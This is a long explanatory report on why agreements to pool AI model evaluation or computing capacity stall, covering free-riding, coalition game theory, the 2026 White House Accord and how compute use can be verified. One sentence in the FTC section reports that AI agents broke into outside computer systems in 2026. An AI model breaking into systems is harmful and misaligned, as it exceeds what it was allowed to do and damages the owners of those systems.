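# Why agreements to share AI evaluation or compute stall during implementation

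## What is shared, and what counts as a stall

AI developers, governments and investors often agree to share expensive work, such as testing AI models or funding a computing facility. Many of these agreements stall after they are signed. The facility opens late or at half its planned size, the partners make separate deals, or the joint tests go ahead but nobody acts on the results.

Shared evaluation is AI model testing in which several parties contribute or use common tests, staff, tools, model access or results. A compute pool is computing capacity that several parties together pay for, own or allocate. Renting capacity from another party does not count as pooling. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, in the Hindustan Times, describes one such rental, Anthropic's May 2026 agreement to lease more than 300 megawatts of computing power from SpaceX. A signed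 or announced arrangement has stalled if it has not begun operating as its parties promised, on time and at the promised scale.

### What an evaluation consists of

An AI evaluation is an empirical test of what a model can do or how it behaves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what evaluators need to run one: compute, access to the model, test sets, tools for running and scoring the tests, and the funding and agreements that keep all of this available over time. Evaluators also need skilled staff, who are scarce.

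Evaluators first decide what to measure, such as a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. They then choose test items, which are single questions or tasks, and write a protocol that fixes the wording of the prompts, how they query the model and how they score its answers. A multiple-choice test needs only an answer key, but open-ended answers need a rubric, which spells out what each score requires, and a person or a second language model to apply it. If the model can run programs during the test, the evaluators put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it should not be able to affect anything else. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government testing bodies, advises evaluators to begin with small runs, keep full logs and record every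 setting. These details matter because a poorly suited prompt can make a model look weaker than it is, and two teams that run nominally the same test under different protocols may get scores that are not comparable.

Testers can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can send questions and read answers. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), architecture and internal activity. Outside testers mostly get black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even this is at the developer's discretion. Testers also have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says experimental white-box methods would need more than 20 business days, but some testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI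 for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

The most obvious reason to share all this is cost. Running nine models once through nine benchmarks, or standard test sets, for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000. Running each test eight times, to find out whether the agents succeed reliably, would cost roughly $320,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports these figures and describes how a developer pays for a set of runs, an academic group pays again to reproduce part of it, and an auditor pays a third time. Almost none of the detailed output is available for the next team to build on.

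Organizations also share evaluation work because regulators and customers have more reason to believe a score that the developer did not produce alone, and because few testing teams include all the biologists, security specialists and speakers of many languages that a broad evaluation needs.

### What a large computing facility needs

A large AI data centre needs chips, electricity, cooling, land, permits, builders and finance, and a shortage of any one can delay the rest. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, requires as much electricity as Seattle uses, a site bigger than 450 football pitches, $32 billion in construction and equipment, a few thousand construction workers and about two years of building.

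A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and servers account for 60% of its total cost of ownership. Servers also age fast, and Epoch AI's model puts the centre's yearly cost at about $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years and about $13 billion if it lasts three. Partners who have already bought chips therefore lose a lot of money for every month they wait for a substation or a permit.

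The size of these bills is one reason to pool compute. The International Energy Agency reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so builders need outside capital. Small buyers struggle because cloud providers now want multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30% of the price up front. Some venture-capital firms have responded by reserving clusters of chips and renting them to the start-ups they back.

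Governments pool compute mainly to give researchers machines they could not otherwise use. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) cites the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, set up in 2018, whose supercomputers researchers can use across national borders. It also describes a cheaper option, in which a government hands out vouchers for commercial cloud services. The government then does not have to find a site, but the machines remain privately owned.

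### Legal forms, and the steps to operation

The parties can put such an arrangement into several legal forms, and the form settles how easily one of them can leave.

- A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do. Courts will usually not enforce it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, has one with the General Services Administration to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI, according to NIST, the standards institute to which CAISI belongs.
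- A joint venture is usually a separate company. The partners hold shares in it, appoint its directors and put in money, land or equipment, which they cannot easily take out again.
- Members of a consortium stay independent and sign a common agreement on dues, tasks and rights in the results.
- A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes rules for its own members and can discipline them, often under a public regulator's eye. American stockbrokers have worked under one for decades.
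- A treaty body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, has the powers that states gave it by treaty, and it can start work only after enough of them have ratified.

All forms of agreement require six steps, though not always in this order. The parties sign the agreement. They fund it, which means paying money in as well as announcing a total. They settle governance rules on who votes, who gets how many chip-hours, and who may publish a bad result. They secure a site or access, which means land, permits and a grid connection for a compute pool, or a working connection to the model and confidentiality terms for shared evaluation. The fifth step is first use, and the sixth is renewal, which people tend to forget. Renewal matters because developers replace their models so often that the results of a one-time joint test soon describe a model no longer in use.

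Even "first use" is hard to date. Epoch AI found, when it tried to compare companies' timelines, that some call a data centre operational on the day it draws power and others on the day its computing clusters come online. Large sites also open in stages, which announcements often describe vaguely. To judge whether a project is late, one must first establish what its backers promised and by when.

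### Five kinds of stall

An arrangement can stall before it starts, when the parties sign but the money, the site or the model access never comes. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said in a story carried by the Hindustan Times that "lots of things have been announced and then canceled". He also complained of projects that end up much smaller than their backers had said, which is a second kind of stall. The builder Crusoe, for instance, cut its planned Goodnight data centre in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. A third kind is delay, which parties most often excuse by saying that everyone else is late too.

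In the fourth kind of stall, two-party deals replace the group agreement. The work may well get done, but not by the group. For example, ten testing bodies that meant to negotiate access together end up with ten separate deals on different terms, and the smaller bodies usually get less.

The last kind of stall is hard to see from outside because staff still run the tests and publish the reports. But no developer delays a release, no agency changes a purchase and no regulator rewrites a rule because of the results. If the parties promised to inform decisions, and after a few rounds nobody can name a decision that would have gone differently without the results, the arrangement has stalled.

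Delays to shared compute need to be compared with delays to other data centres. Sims reports in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* that analysts at Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of the AI data centres due in the United States in 2026 to be delayed or cancelled. The IEA calculated in 2025 that grid constraints alone could delay about 20% of the data centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030. The large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. These figures cover data centres in general, whether pooled or not, so a compute pool opening a year late is only weak evidence that sharing caused the delay. The evidence would be stronger if the pool was delayed more than comparable facilities with a single owner.

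A project has stalled if it does not go ahead even though its combined benefit to members, V, is greater than their remaining cost of finishing it, C. If V is less than C, the members are right to drop the project, however much they have already spent. For example, a group loses nothing when it stops paying for a benchmark on which every leading model scores near the maximum, because the benchmark no longer separates strong models from weak ones. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability, which also looks sensible.

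Outsiders rarely know V or C, and partners who have fallen out have a strong incentive to describe the result as a change of strategy. The members' later actions are therefore a better guide than their announcements. If they buy the same thing separately at a higher total price, they still needed it.

### Rivalry, exclusion and free-riding

Economists classify what people share by whether it is rival and whether it is excludable. Something is rival if one party's use leaves less for the others, and excludable if the group can withhold it from those who do not contribute. Chip-hours are rival because an hour that one party uses is lost to everyone else, whereas any number of people can copy a test result without using it up.

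| What the parties share | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can non-contributors be kept out? |
|---|---|---|
| Published test results | No | No |
| Unpublished test results | No | Yes |
| Private test items | Not through copying, but a leak can ruin them | Yes, until a leak |
| Rate-limited access to a model | Yes | Yes |
| Chip-hours | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer accidents, more public trust | No | No |

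Free-riding means benefiting from what others contribute without contributing oneself, and it threatens every item in the table with "No" in the last column. Suppose a test costs c and its result is worth b to each of n developers. The group gains from running the test if nb is greater than c, but a developer who pays alone gains only if b is greater than c. Free-riding is a problem when the first condition holds and the second doesn't. One full run of PaperBench, a benchmark in which an AI agent tries to reproduce published research, costs about $9,500. If the result were worth $3,000 to each of five developers, the group would gain $5,500 overall, but a developer that paid alone would lose $6,500, so each would rather wait for another to pay.

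In theory, showing the result only to those who pay solves this problem. If the five split the bill at $1,900 each, each gains $1,100. But secrecy defeats much of the purpose of a safety test, which is to let outsiders judge a model's safety. It also can't withhold the benefits in the bottom row, since a developer that paid for no testing still profits when its rivals' models cause fewer accidents.

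Test items are easy to copy, but a model that has trained on them will score higher than it should. Many evaluators therefore keep private sets that they never release, a practice that *Eval Factsheets* (2025) describes. If a coalition of developers pools its test items, each member receives the items that its own model will be tested on. Evaluators can also compete for access to a model. Axios reported that outside testers often share a single connection with a cap on queries and quickly hit the limit.

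The main difficulty in a compute pool is dividing a fixed number of hours among members who all want more. Free-riding is a smaller worry, because the operator can refuse hours to anyone who has not paid. Allocation is difficult even for a single owner. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer, later cut his team's computing allocation in favour of another project, and soon lost him to OpenAI. Google at least has executives who can overrule everyone else, whereas independent partners have to write that power into a contract. Shared evaluation will therefore probably suffer mainly from members who contribute too little, and compute pools from disputes over allocation.

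### Six explanations

People who follow these agreements give six main reasons for the stalls. The reasons overlap but call for different remedies. For example, an inspector's power to issue fines doesn't help when a town has refused a building permit.

1. No one is able and willing to detect a breach and make it costly, say critics of voluntary pledges such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI companies signed in September 2026 and which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, covered.
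2. The parties mean what they sign but lack the staff, money and agreed measures to carry it out, a view common among testers and standards officials, and one that fits the admission in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices are only starting to emerge.
3. Too many parties have to say yes, according to developers and builders, among them Anthropic, which in 2025 blamed yearslong delays on overlapping federal, state and local permits.
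4. Partners fall out over who controls what they are building, an explanation popular with investors and business reporters who follow ventures such as Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project, which TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* described as behind schedule.
5. A few members design the tests and control the machines while the rest supply labour and data, so joining brings little authority, as Adan and colleagues and other scholars of unequal participation in AI argue.
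6. Competitors hold back because they fear antitrust law, guard their secrets and put their own interests first, a reading that competition lawyers and economists favour and that bears directly on the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), the working name of an industry body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan.

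## The case that agreements fail for want of enforcement

Some people argue that agreements stall because nobody will detect and punish a breach. Their argument doesn't require that anyone signed in bad faith. A party can want a joint project to succeed and still be better off if its partners provide the resources. If all the parties expect this, they will either break their promises or promise very little in the first place.

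### Why members pay too little

The American economist Mancur Olson set out the reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a common interest would each rather free-ride than help pursue it, contrary to many scholars' assumption that they would organise. He concluded that large groups get shared benefits only if someone can compel members to contribute, as a state does with taxes, or if contributors receive something extra, as American farmers did when they joined farm organisations that sold cheap insurance.

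Small groups have better prospects, because one member may value the benefit enough to fund it alone. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, fall between small and large groups. None of them gains enough from industry-wide testing to pay for all of it, but they are few enough to notice when one stops paying. Olson thought such a group might succeed, but only with some organisation.

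Suppose six developers can each pay 10 for a set of safety tests, and each set is worth 4 to every developer, including the one that paid. If all six pay, each receives 24 in benefits and nets 14. If one stops paying while the other five continue, it gets 20, because it saves 10 and loses only 4 in benefits. This holds for every developer, however many of the others pay, so without an agreement nobody pays and everybody gets 0.

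Signing an agreement may not help much. No world government can punish a state for leaving a treaty, so in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) the economist Scott Barrett looked for agreements that no member gains by leaving. In his model, each party first decides whether to join. The members then choose whatever is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. In the example, a coalition of k members will pay only if 4k is more than 10, so it needs at least three members.

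| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 16 |
| 6 | 14 | – | 20 |

Only a coalition of three companies would both contribute and stay together. If one of the three left, the other two would stop contributing and the leaver would lose its gain of 2. No outsider would want to join, because its gain would fall from 12 to 6. The six companies together gain 42, half of the 84 they would gain if everyone contributed.

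The coalition shrinks as the tests become more valuable. If each set were worth 6 to every developer, two members would be enough to make contributing worthwhile, and the other four would benefit without contributing. If each set were worth only 1.8, the coalition would need all six developers and all six would stay, but each would gain only 0.8. Barrett found the same pattern in more general versions of the model, where large coalitions last mainly when cooperation adds little to what the parties would have got without it.

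The model assumes that outsiders get the full benefit, which is true of fewer accidents and greater public trust but not of unpublished test results. Requiring deposits or excluding non-payers would change its results. The model also assumes that the parties decide on membership only once, whereas companies that test AI models together deal with each other repeatedly.

### How long a breach stays hidden

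Suppose the six developers decide again in every round whether to pay, and all of them stop paying for good once they discover that one has stopped. Each developer's choice then depends partly on its discount factor, d, which is the present value of 1 received in the next round. This factor is lower for a company that is impatient or doubts the arrangement will last.

Let L be the number of rounds before the others discover a breach. A developer that always pays gets 14 in every round, which is worth 14/(1 − d) in total. One that stops paying gets 20 a round for L rounds and then nothing, which is worth 20(1 − d^L)/(1 − d). Paying is the better choice if 14 is at least 20(1 − d^L), which simplifies to

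d^L ≥ 0.3.

If a breach stays hidden for one round, a company will keep contributing as long as d, the weight it gives the next round relative to this one, is at least 0.30. The minimum rises to 0.74 if a breach stays hidden for four rounds, and to 0.90 for twelve. In a group that pools tests for each major model release and audits contributions once a year, a breach can go unseen for four rounds if members release a model every quarter. A company that expects to be in a different business or alliance within a year or two then has little reason to be honest.

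Better monitoring can therefore substitute for greater patience. Nobody can do much to make a competitor more patient in the middle of a race, but partners can decide how often they check for breaches. A heavy penalty is of little use if they discover the breach years later.

The threat to stop cooperating is weak, though, because when the five honest developers discover the cheat, each would get 10 by carrying on without it and 0 by stopping. They will be tempted to carry on, and the threat won't deter a cheat who foresees this. Monitoring shared evaluation also requires judgment. A member can pay its dues on time and still hand over stale test questions or its least experienced staff, and its partners may not be able to tell shirking from a bad quarter. If they stop cooperating at every suspicion, the arrangement will collapse by accident.

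### Kept promises that asked for little

States mostly comply with their treaties, which seems to count against the view that agreements fail for want of enforcement. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took this as a sign that lapses come mainly from limited capacity and unclear terms. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that the good record may only reflect what governments are willing to sign.

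"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines an agreement's depth as how far it moves the parties from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement gives the parties little reason to cheat, just as almost all drivers would obey a speed limit of 300 kilometres an hour without any police. As an agreement gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows, and so does the punishment needed to deter it. Parties that can't punish each other therefore tend to sign shallow agreements and keep them, and we can't infer from their high rate of compliance whether a deeper agreement would have survived without enforcement.

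The argument is strong, but it can become impossible to refute, because its supporters can blame weak enforcement for every broken promise and say that every kept promise required little change. Testing it requires separate evidence of what the parties would have done without an agreement, which statistical studies of treaties try to provide. The evidence on AI companies is more limited, but researchers have scored two earlier sets of voluntary promises in some detail.

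### How companies kept the promises of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

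The companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The promises carried no penalty, yet the average is well above zero, so the strongest version of the enforcement view, that such promises are worthless, looks wrong. The details fit Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument better. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they have a strong commercial reason to advertise. The average for marking AI-made audio and images so that people can recognise them was 92%, but that includes eight companies that made no such models and had nothing to mark. The other eight averaged 84%.

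The results on sharing information matter most for joint testing. Every company got the point for belonging to a forum, because all of them had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Wang and colleagues found evidence for only seven of them that information about risks was passing through a forum. Two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, got the point for sharing information with the government because of their agreements to let the institute test their models.

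The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit 17%.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose how would score zero, and it might have good reasons for not disclosing. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. The researchers suspect the early signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the promises.

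At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more demanding promise, which twenty eventually joined. Each agreed to publish a safety framework stating which risks it would find intolerable and what it would do if a model reached them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework by November 2025.

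A missing document is among the easiest breaches to detect, since anyone can check for it online. Yet eight signatories, 40% of the total, went without one for a year and a half without obvious consequences. Some of them may have stopped building frontier models, which would be a fair excuse. Still, the case suggests that quick detection achieves little if nobody acts on it.

The twelve companies that did publish a framework left themselves a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the newest of these scorings, rated the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have reached 54%, so the difficulty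 of the standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

These percentages measure what a company has promised on paper, not whether it keeps the promise, and in many cases nobody could tell whether it does. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Several define acceptable risk by comparison with their competitors, so they could all lower their standards together. Some later versions were weaker than earlier ones, without a clear explanation. In the repeated game, a promise this loose makes L infinite, because no observation would count as a breach.

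### The White House Accord

The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence is shorter and in some respects even looser. President Trump signed the one-page pledge with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD, along with Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

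The signatories described four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
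3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Connor Martin used to negotiate agreements with companies as deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks. In *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), he points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" put the pact's layers in place. He writes that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could ever prove them false. The companies use "will" only once, when they promise to meet regularly to work on standards.

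Martin's reading is a little harsh. Near the end of the accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, the signatories make a clumsily worded promise: "each of our companies are committed to doing this."

There is no penalty for breaking the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The National Law Review lists what a legally binding version would have needed. No federal agency supervises compliance. The companies choose and pay their own auditors. There are no rules on the auditors' qualifications or independence, how they test or what they must report, and nobody has to publish the results. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* cites the governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky, who added that the text does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or provide a way to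 measure either.

The Accord also went nine weeks without deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on five. Elon Musk had signed for xAI, but the White House now listed SpaceX in its place. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines, and the last column of the table shows how much of each commitment an outsider could check.

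| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
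| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether the company is keeping to the Accord | Whether the company reports a meeting |

The dates make the commitments more precise, because a company can clearly fail to "hire an external auditor by 31 December" in a way it could not clearly fail a "should". The companies also accepted the dates without any new threat of punishment, apparently because the White House kept calling them to meetings, which is evidence against the idea that only penalties move companies. The commitments are still easy to meet, however. The companies must hire the auditors by a set date, but the audits have no deadline. The companies have also promised only that they "will aim to" convene the board committees, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA (2026).

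American law requires that any agreement CFIUS makes to reduce a security risk be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and Martin proposes the same test for the Accord. The Accord does moderately well on effectiveness. Businesses and regulators have long relied on internal controls, outside auditors and a board that hears bad news directly. But each company writes its own minimum standards, so an auditor can confirm that controls work as intended without showing that they are strong enough.

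The Accord is weaker on verification, since outsiders will mostly learn what the companies choose to tell them. The task force could monitor progress by continuing to meet, but it is not required to, and the signatories are not required to hand over their audit reports. The text also does not provide for enforcement. CFIUS can insist on strict terms because a company that refuses them may lose the deal it wants approved, whereas the Accord's signatories were not seeking approval for anything.

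Signing also didn't change companies' financial incentives. Martin argues that a company will move money, staff and computing power from capability to safety only if the next dollar spent on safety earns as much as one spent on capability. According to its leaked share-offering documents, Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025. A company losing that much can't easily move its best researchers off the products it hopes will end the losses.

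The Accord may be shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, meaning that it requires little its signatories would not have done anyway. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a sharply critical commentary, claims that every signatory already operates all four layers, and that the companies agreed to less than they had just publicly demanded. The second claim is well founded. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a law requiring outside audits and permanent evaluators inside the companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said he agreed.

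The claim that the companies already do everything in the Accord goes too far. Of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025, seven scored zero on the role of internal audit, and only Anthropic's described a dedicated risk executive in detail. Companies may do more than they write down, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that many developers already have internal safety teams. The Accord probably asks some signatories for almost nothing new and others for modest changes. Observers could learn more when an audit first finds a serious fault shortly before a profitable release.

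### Whether a broken pledge counts as deception

The Accord may have more legal force than its text suggests. A company that breaks a public promise may have deceived its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can pursue deception under existing law. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC asks whether a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and whether it is material, meaning it matters to the consumer's decision.

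A company that announced an independent auditor and never hired one would clearly risk an FTC investigation, especially if it sold its models to hospitals or banks that cared about the audit. Most companies under investigation settle, and the terms can be onerous. Kelley Drye's *The FTC's 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome And Unfair* (2026) describes orders that combine payments, bans and record-keeping, often with years of monitoring by an outside firm. Orders that the FTC issues itself last 20 years, and compliance often costs tens of millions of dollars. Kelley Drye is a law firm that wants these orders shortened, so it has an interest in stressing the burden. But it counts at least 21 new actions between January 2018 and May 2025 against parties already under an order, which suggests that the FTC does check on companies after they settle.

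Such an order would shorten the time that a second breach could stay hidden, as the repeated game requires. But the FTC would first have to catch and prove a first breach, and the loose wording protects the companies. It would be hard to show that a company misled anyone if it hired an auditor but gave it only three days and capped access to the model.

The remedy is also designed to protect consumers rather than the other parties to an agreement. Suppose one member of a testing coalition quietly contributes less than it promised. Its partners bear the loss, but they can't sue under the FTC Act, which only the agency can enforce, and consumers may never have heard of the arrangement. Companies can also protect themselves by promising less. A lawyer who worries about deception claims will advise a client to write "may" instead of "will", or to withdraw a commitment openly before breaking it,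 which makes the agreement shallower.

It is uncertain whether the FTC would want to bring such a case. In 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, it opened an investigation of several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the agency still pursues companies for false statements about what their AI products can do, but has retreated from cases about the capabilities themselves.

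The FTC has also set aside one of its own orders. Wiggin & Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the agency dropped a 2024 order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews, partly on the grounds that the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation. Because new leadership can set aside FTC orders, a company may take the threat of one less seriously. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the Accord's deadlines, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He will hear early if a company falls behind, but he may be reluctant to declare his own administration's agreement a failure.

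California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The maximum fine is also small for companies of this size, since Anthropic lost about that much every hour in 2025.

### What partners can verify about compute

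Monitoring is easier in a compute pool, at least on the shared machines. The operator has to record chip-hours for billing, so it will notice within a billing period if a member takes more than its share. Promises about what a company does on its own machines are harder to monitor, such as a pledge to spend a tenth of its computing power on safety research or not to train models above a certain size.

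*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical ways of checking or enforcing such agreements and rates how close each is to use. Regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain have so far relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Some tools do exist. Cloud providers' billing records already contain most of the relevant information about their customers, but they don't cover a company that owns its data centres. Electricity meters can show that a large cluster is running, but on their own they can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

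Software that classifies jobs by their power and network use has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. But the customers in those trials were not trying to hide anything, and researchers have not yet systematically tested the method against customers who are.

A meter built into the chip would be more convincing. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that record how many calculations they perform, but the designers meant them for debugging, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop a secure version, and another four years to get it into enough machines. If they had started in April 2026, when he wrote, rivals could begin to rely on such meters between late 2031 and 2034.

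## The case that parties lack capacity and agreed measures

Some lawyers and officials think most broken agreements involve parties who intend to comply but aren't sure exactly what they promised or can't yet do it. Scholars call this the managerial view, because its supporters would rather manage a breach than punish it. Rivals who must wait until the 2030s for a trustworthy chip meter, for example, lack a tool, and heavier penalties can't solve that problem.

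### Why willing parties break their promises

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) start by assuming that states generally intend to honour their treaties. They concede that nobody can prove this, or the opposing view that states keep treaties only when it suits them. But they think the assumption is reasonable because officials don't have time to reconsider every commitment, so they follow the rule unless something changes. They add that negotiators have usually already fitted the treaty to their governments' interests, and that most governments feel some duty to obey the law.

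Chayes and Chayes attribute most breaches to three causes, one of which is vague language. Negotiators can't foresee every case, and they often settle a disagreement with a phrase that each side can read its own way. The 1972 treaty on missile defences, for example, required early-warning radars to stand on the "periphery" of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably allowed, and then built one about 700 kilometres away, which it eventually admitted was a breach. More detailed wording doesn't always solve the problem, because it also creates loopholes.

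Agreements also stall because parties lack the capacity to carry them out. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but one that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% has to pass laws, write regulations and police its power stations and drivers. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their yearly use of the chemicals it controls. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the figures without technical help.

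The third cause is time. Large economic changes take years, so a country may look as if it is breaking a treaty when it is only partway through carrying it out. Treaties can also start small. The 1985 ozone convention required no cuts. Two years later the parties agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by the same date.

Each cause has its own remedy: a procedure for settling what the words mean, money and technical help, or a timetable that allows for delay. Chayes and Chayes also want parties to explain their conduct in front of the others. Once every excuse has been answered, a government must either comply or openly defy the rule, and few governments are comfortable with open defiance. In their 1995 book, *The New Sovereignty*, they argue that looking for treaties with "teeth" is a mistake because sanctions are rare,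 costly and hard to organise. They allow for exceptions, such as Japan's agreement to a pause in whaling, which came only after the United States threatened trade sanctions.

### What the managerial view predicts

If agreements fail because they lack enforcement, breaches should be most common where cheating brings large gains and is hard to detect. The managerial view instead predicts most breaches where the task is difficult, the terms are unclear or the party is short of staff, even if nobody gains by failing. It also predicts that performance will improve with practice, and with help even when penalties stay the same. Chayes and Chayes also expect most members to keep complying when a few defect, and think scholars have exaggerated the free-rider problem.

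For example, treaties from 1954 onward limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea with their ballast water. Governments kept tightening the limits, but the results were modest because they could rarely measure what a captain had discharged. In 1978 they instead required new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, where it can't mix with oil. This cost the owners more, but port officials could easily check for the tanks, and compliance came close to 100%.

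Both sides can cite this case as support. Governments succeeded by rewriting the rule, as the managerial view recommends, but the new rule worked partly because it made breaches easy to detect. A testing coalition could do the same by requiring members to use common software and hand over complete logs. Partners could check both more easily than a promise to test "rigorously".

### What ten testing bodies learned by testing together

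The International Network is a good place to look for capacity problems because its members are government bodies that don't sell AI models, so they have less reason than companies to shirk or skew a result. According to EOC's *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the group grew out of a statement governments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November that year.

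Between October and November 2024, three members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the American, British and Singaporean institutes, held a trial run. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in fourteen languages. The network acknowledged that models had probably already mastered the mathematics and reading tests. The staff mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together, and they met every week. In February 2025 members published another exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), on whether results change with the language of the test. Members learned from both exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", in the words of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

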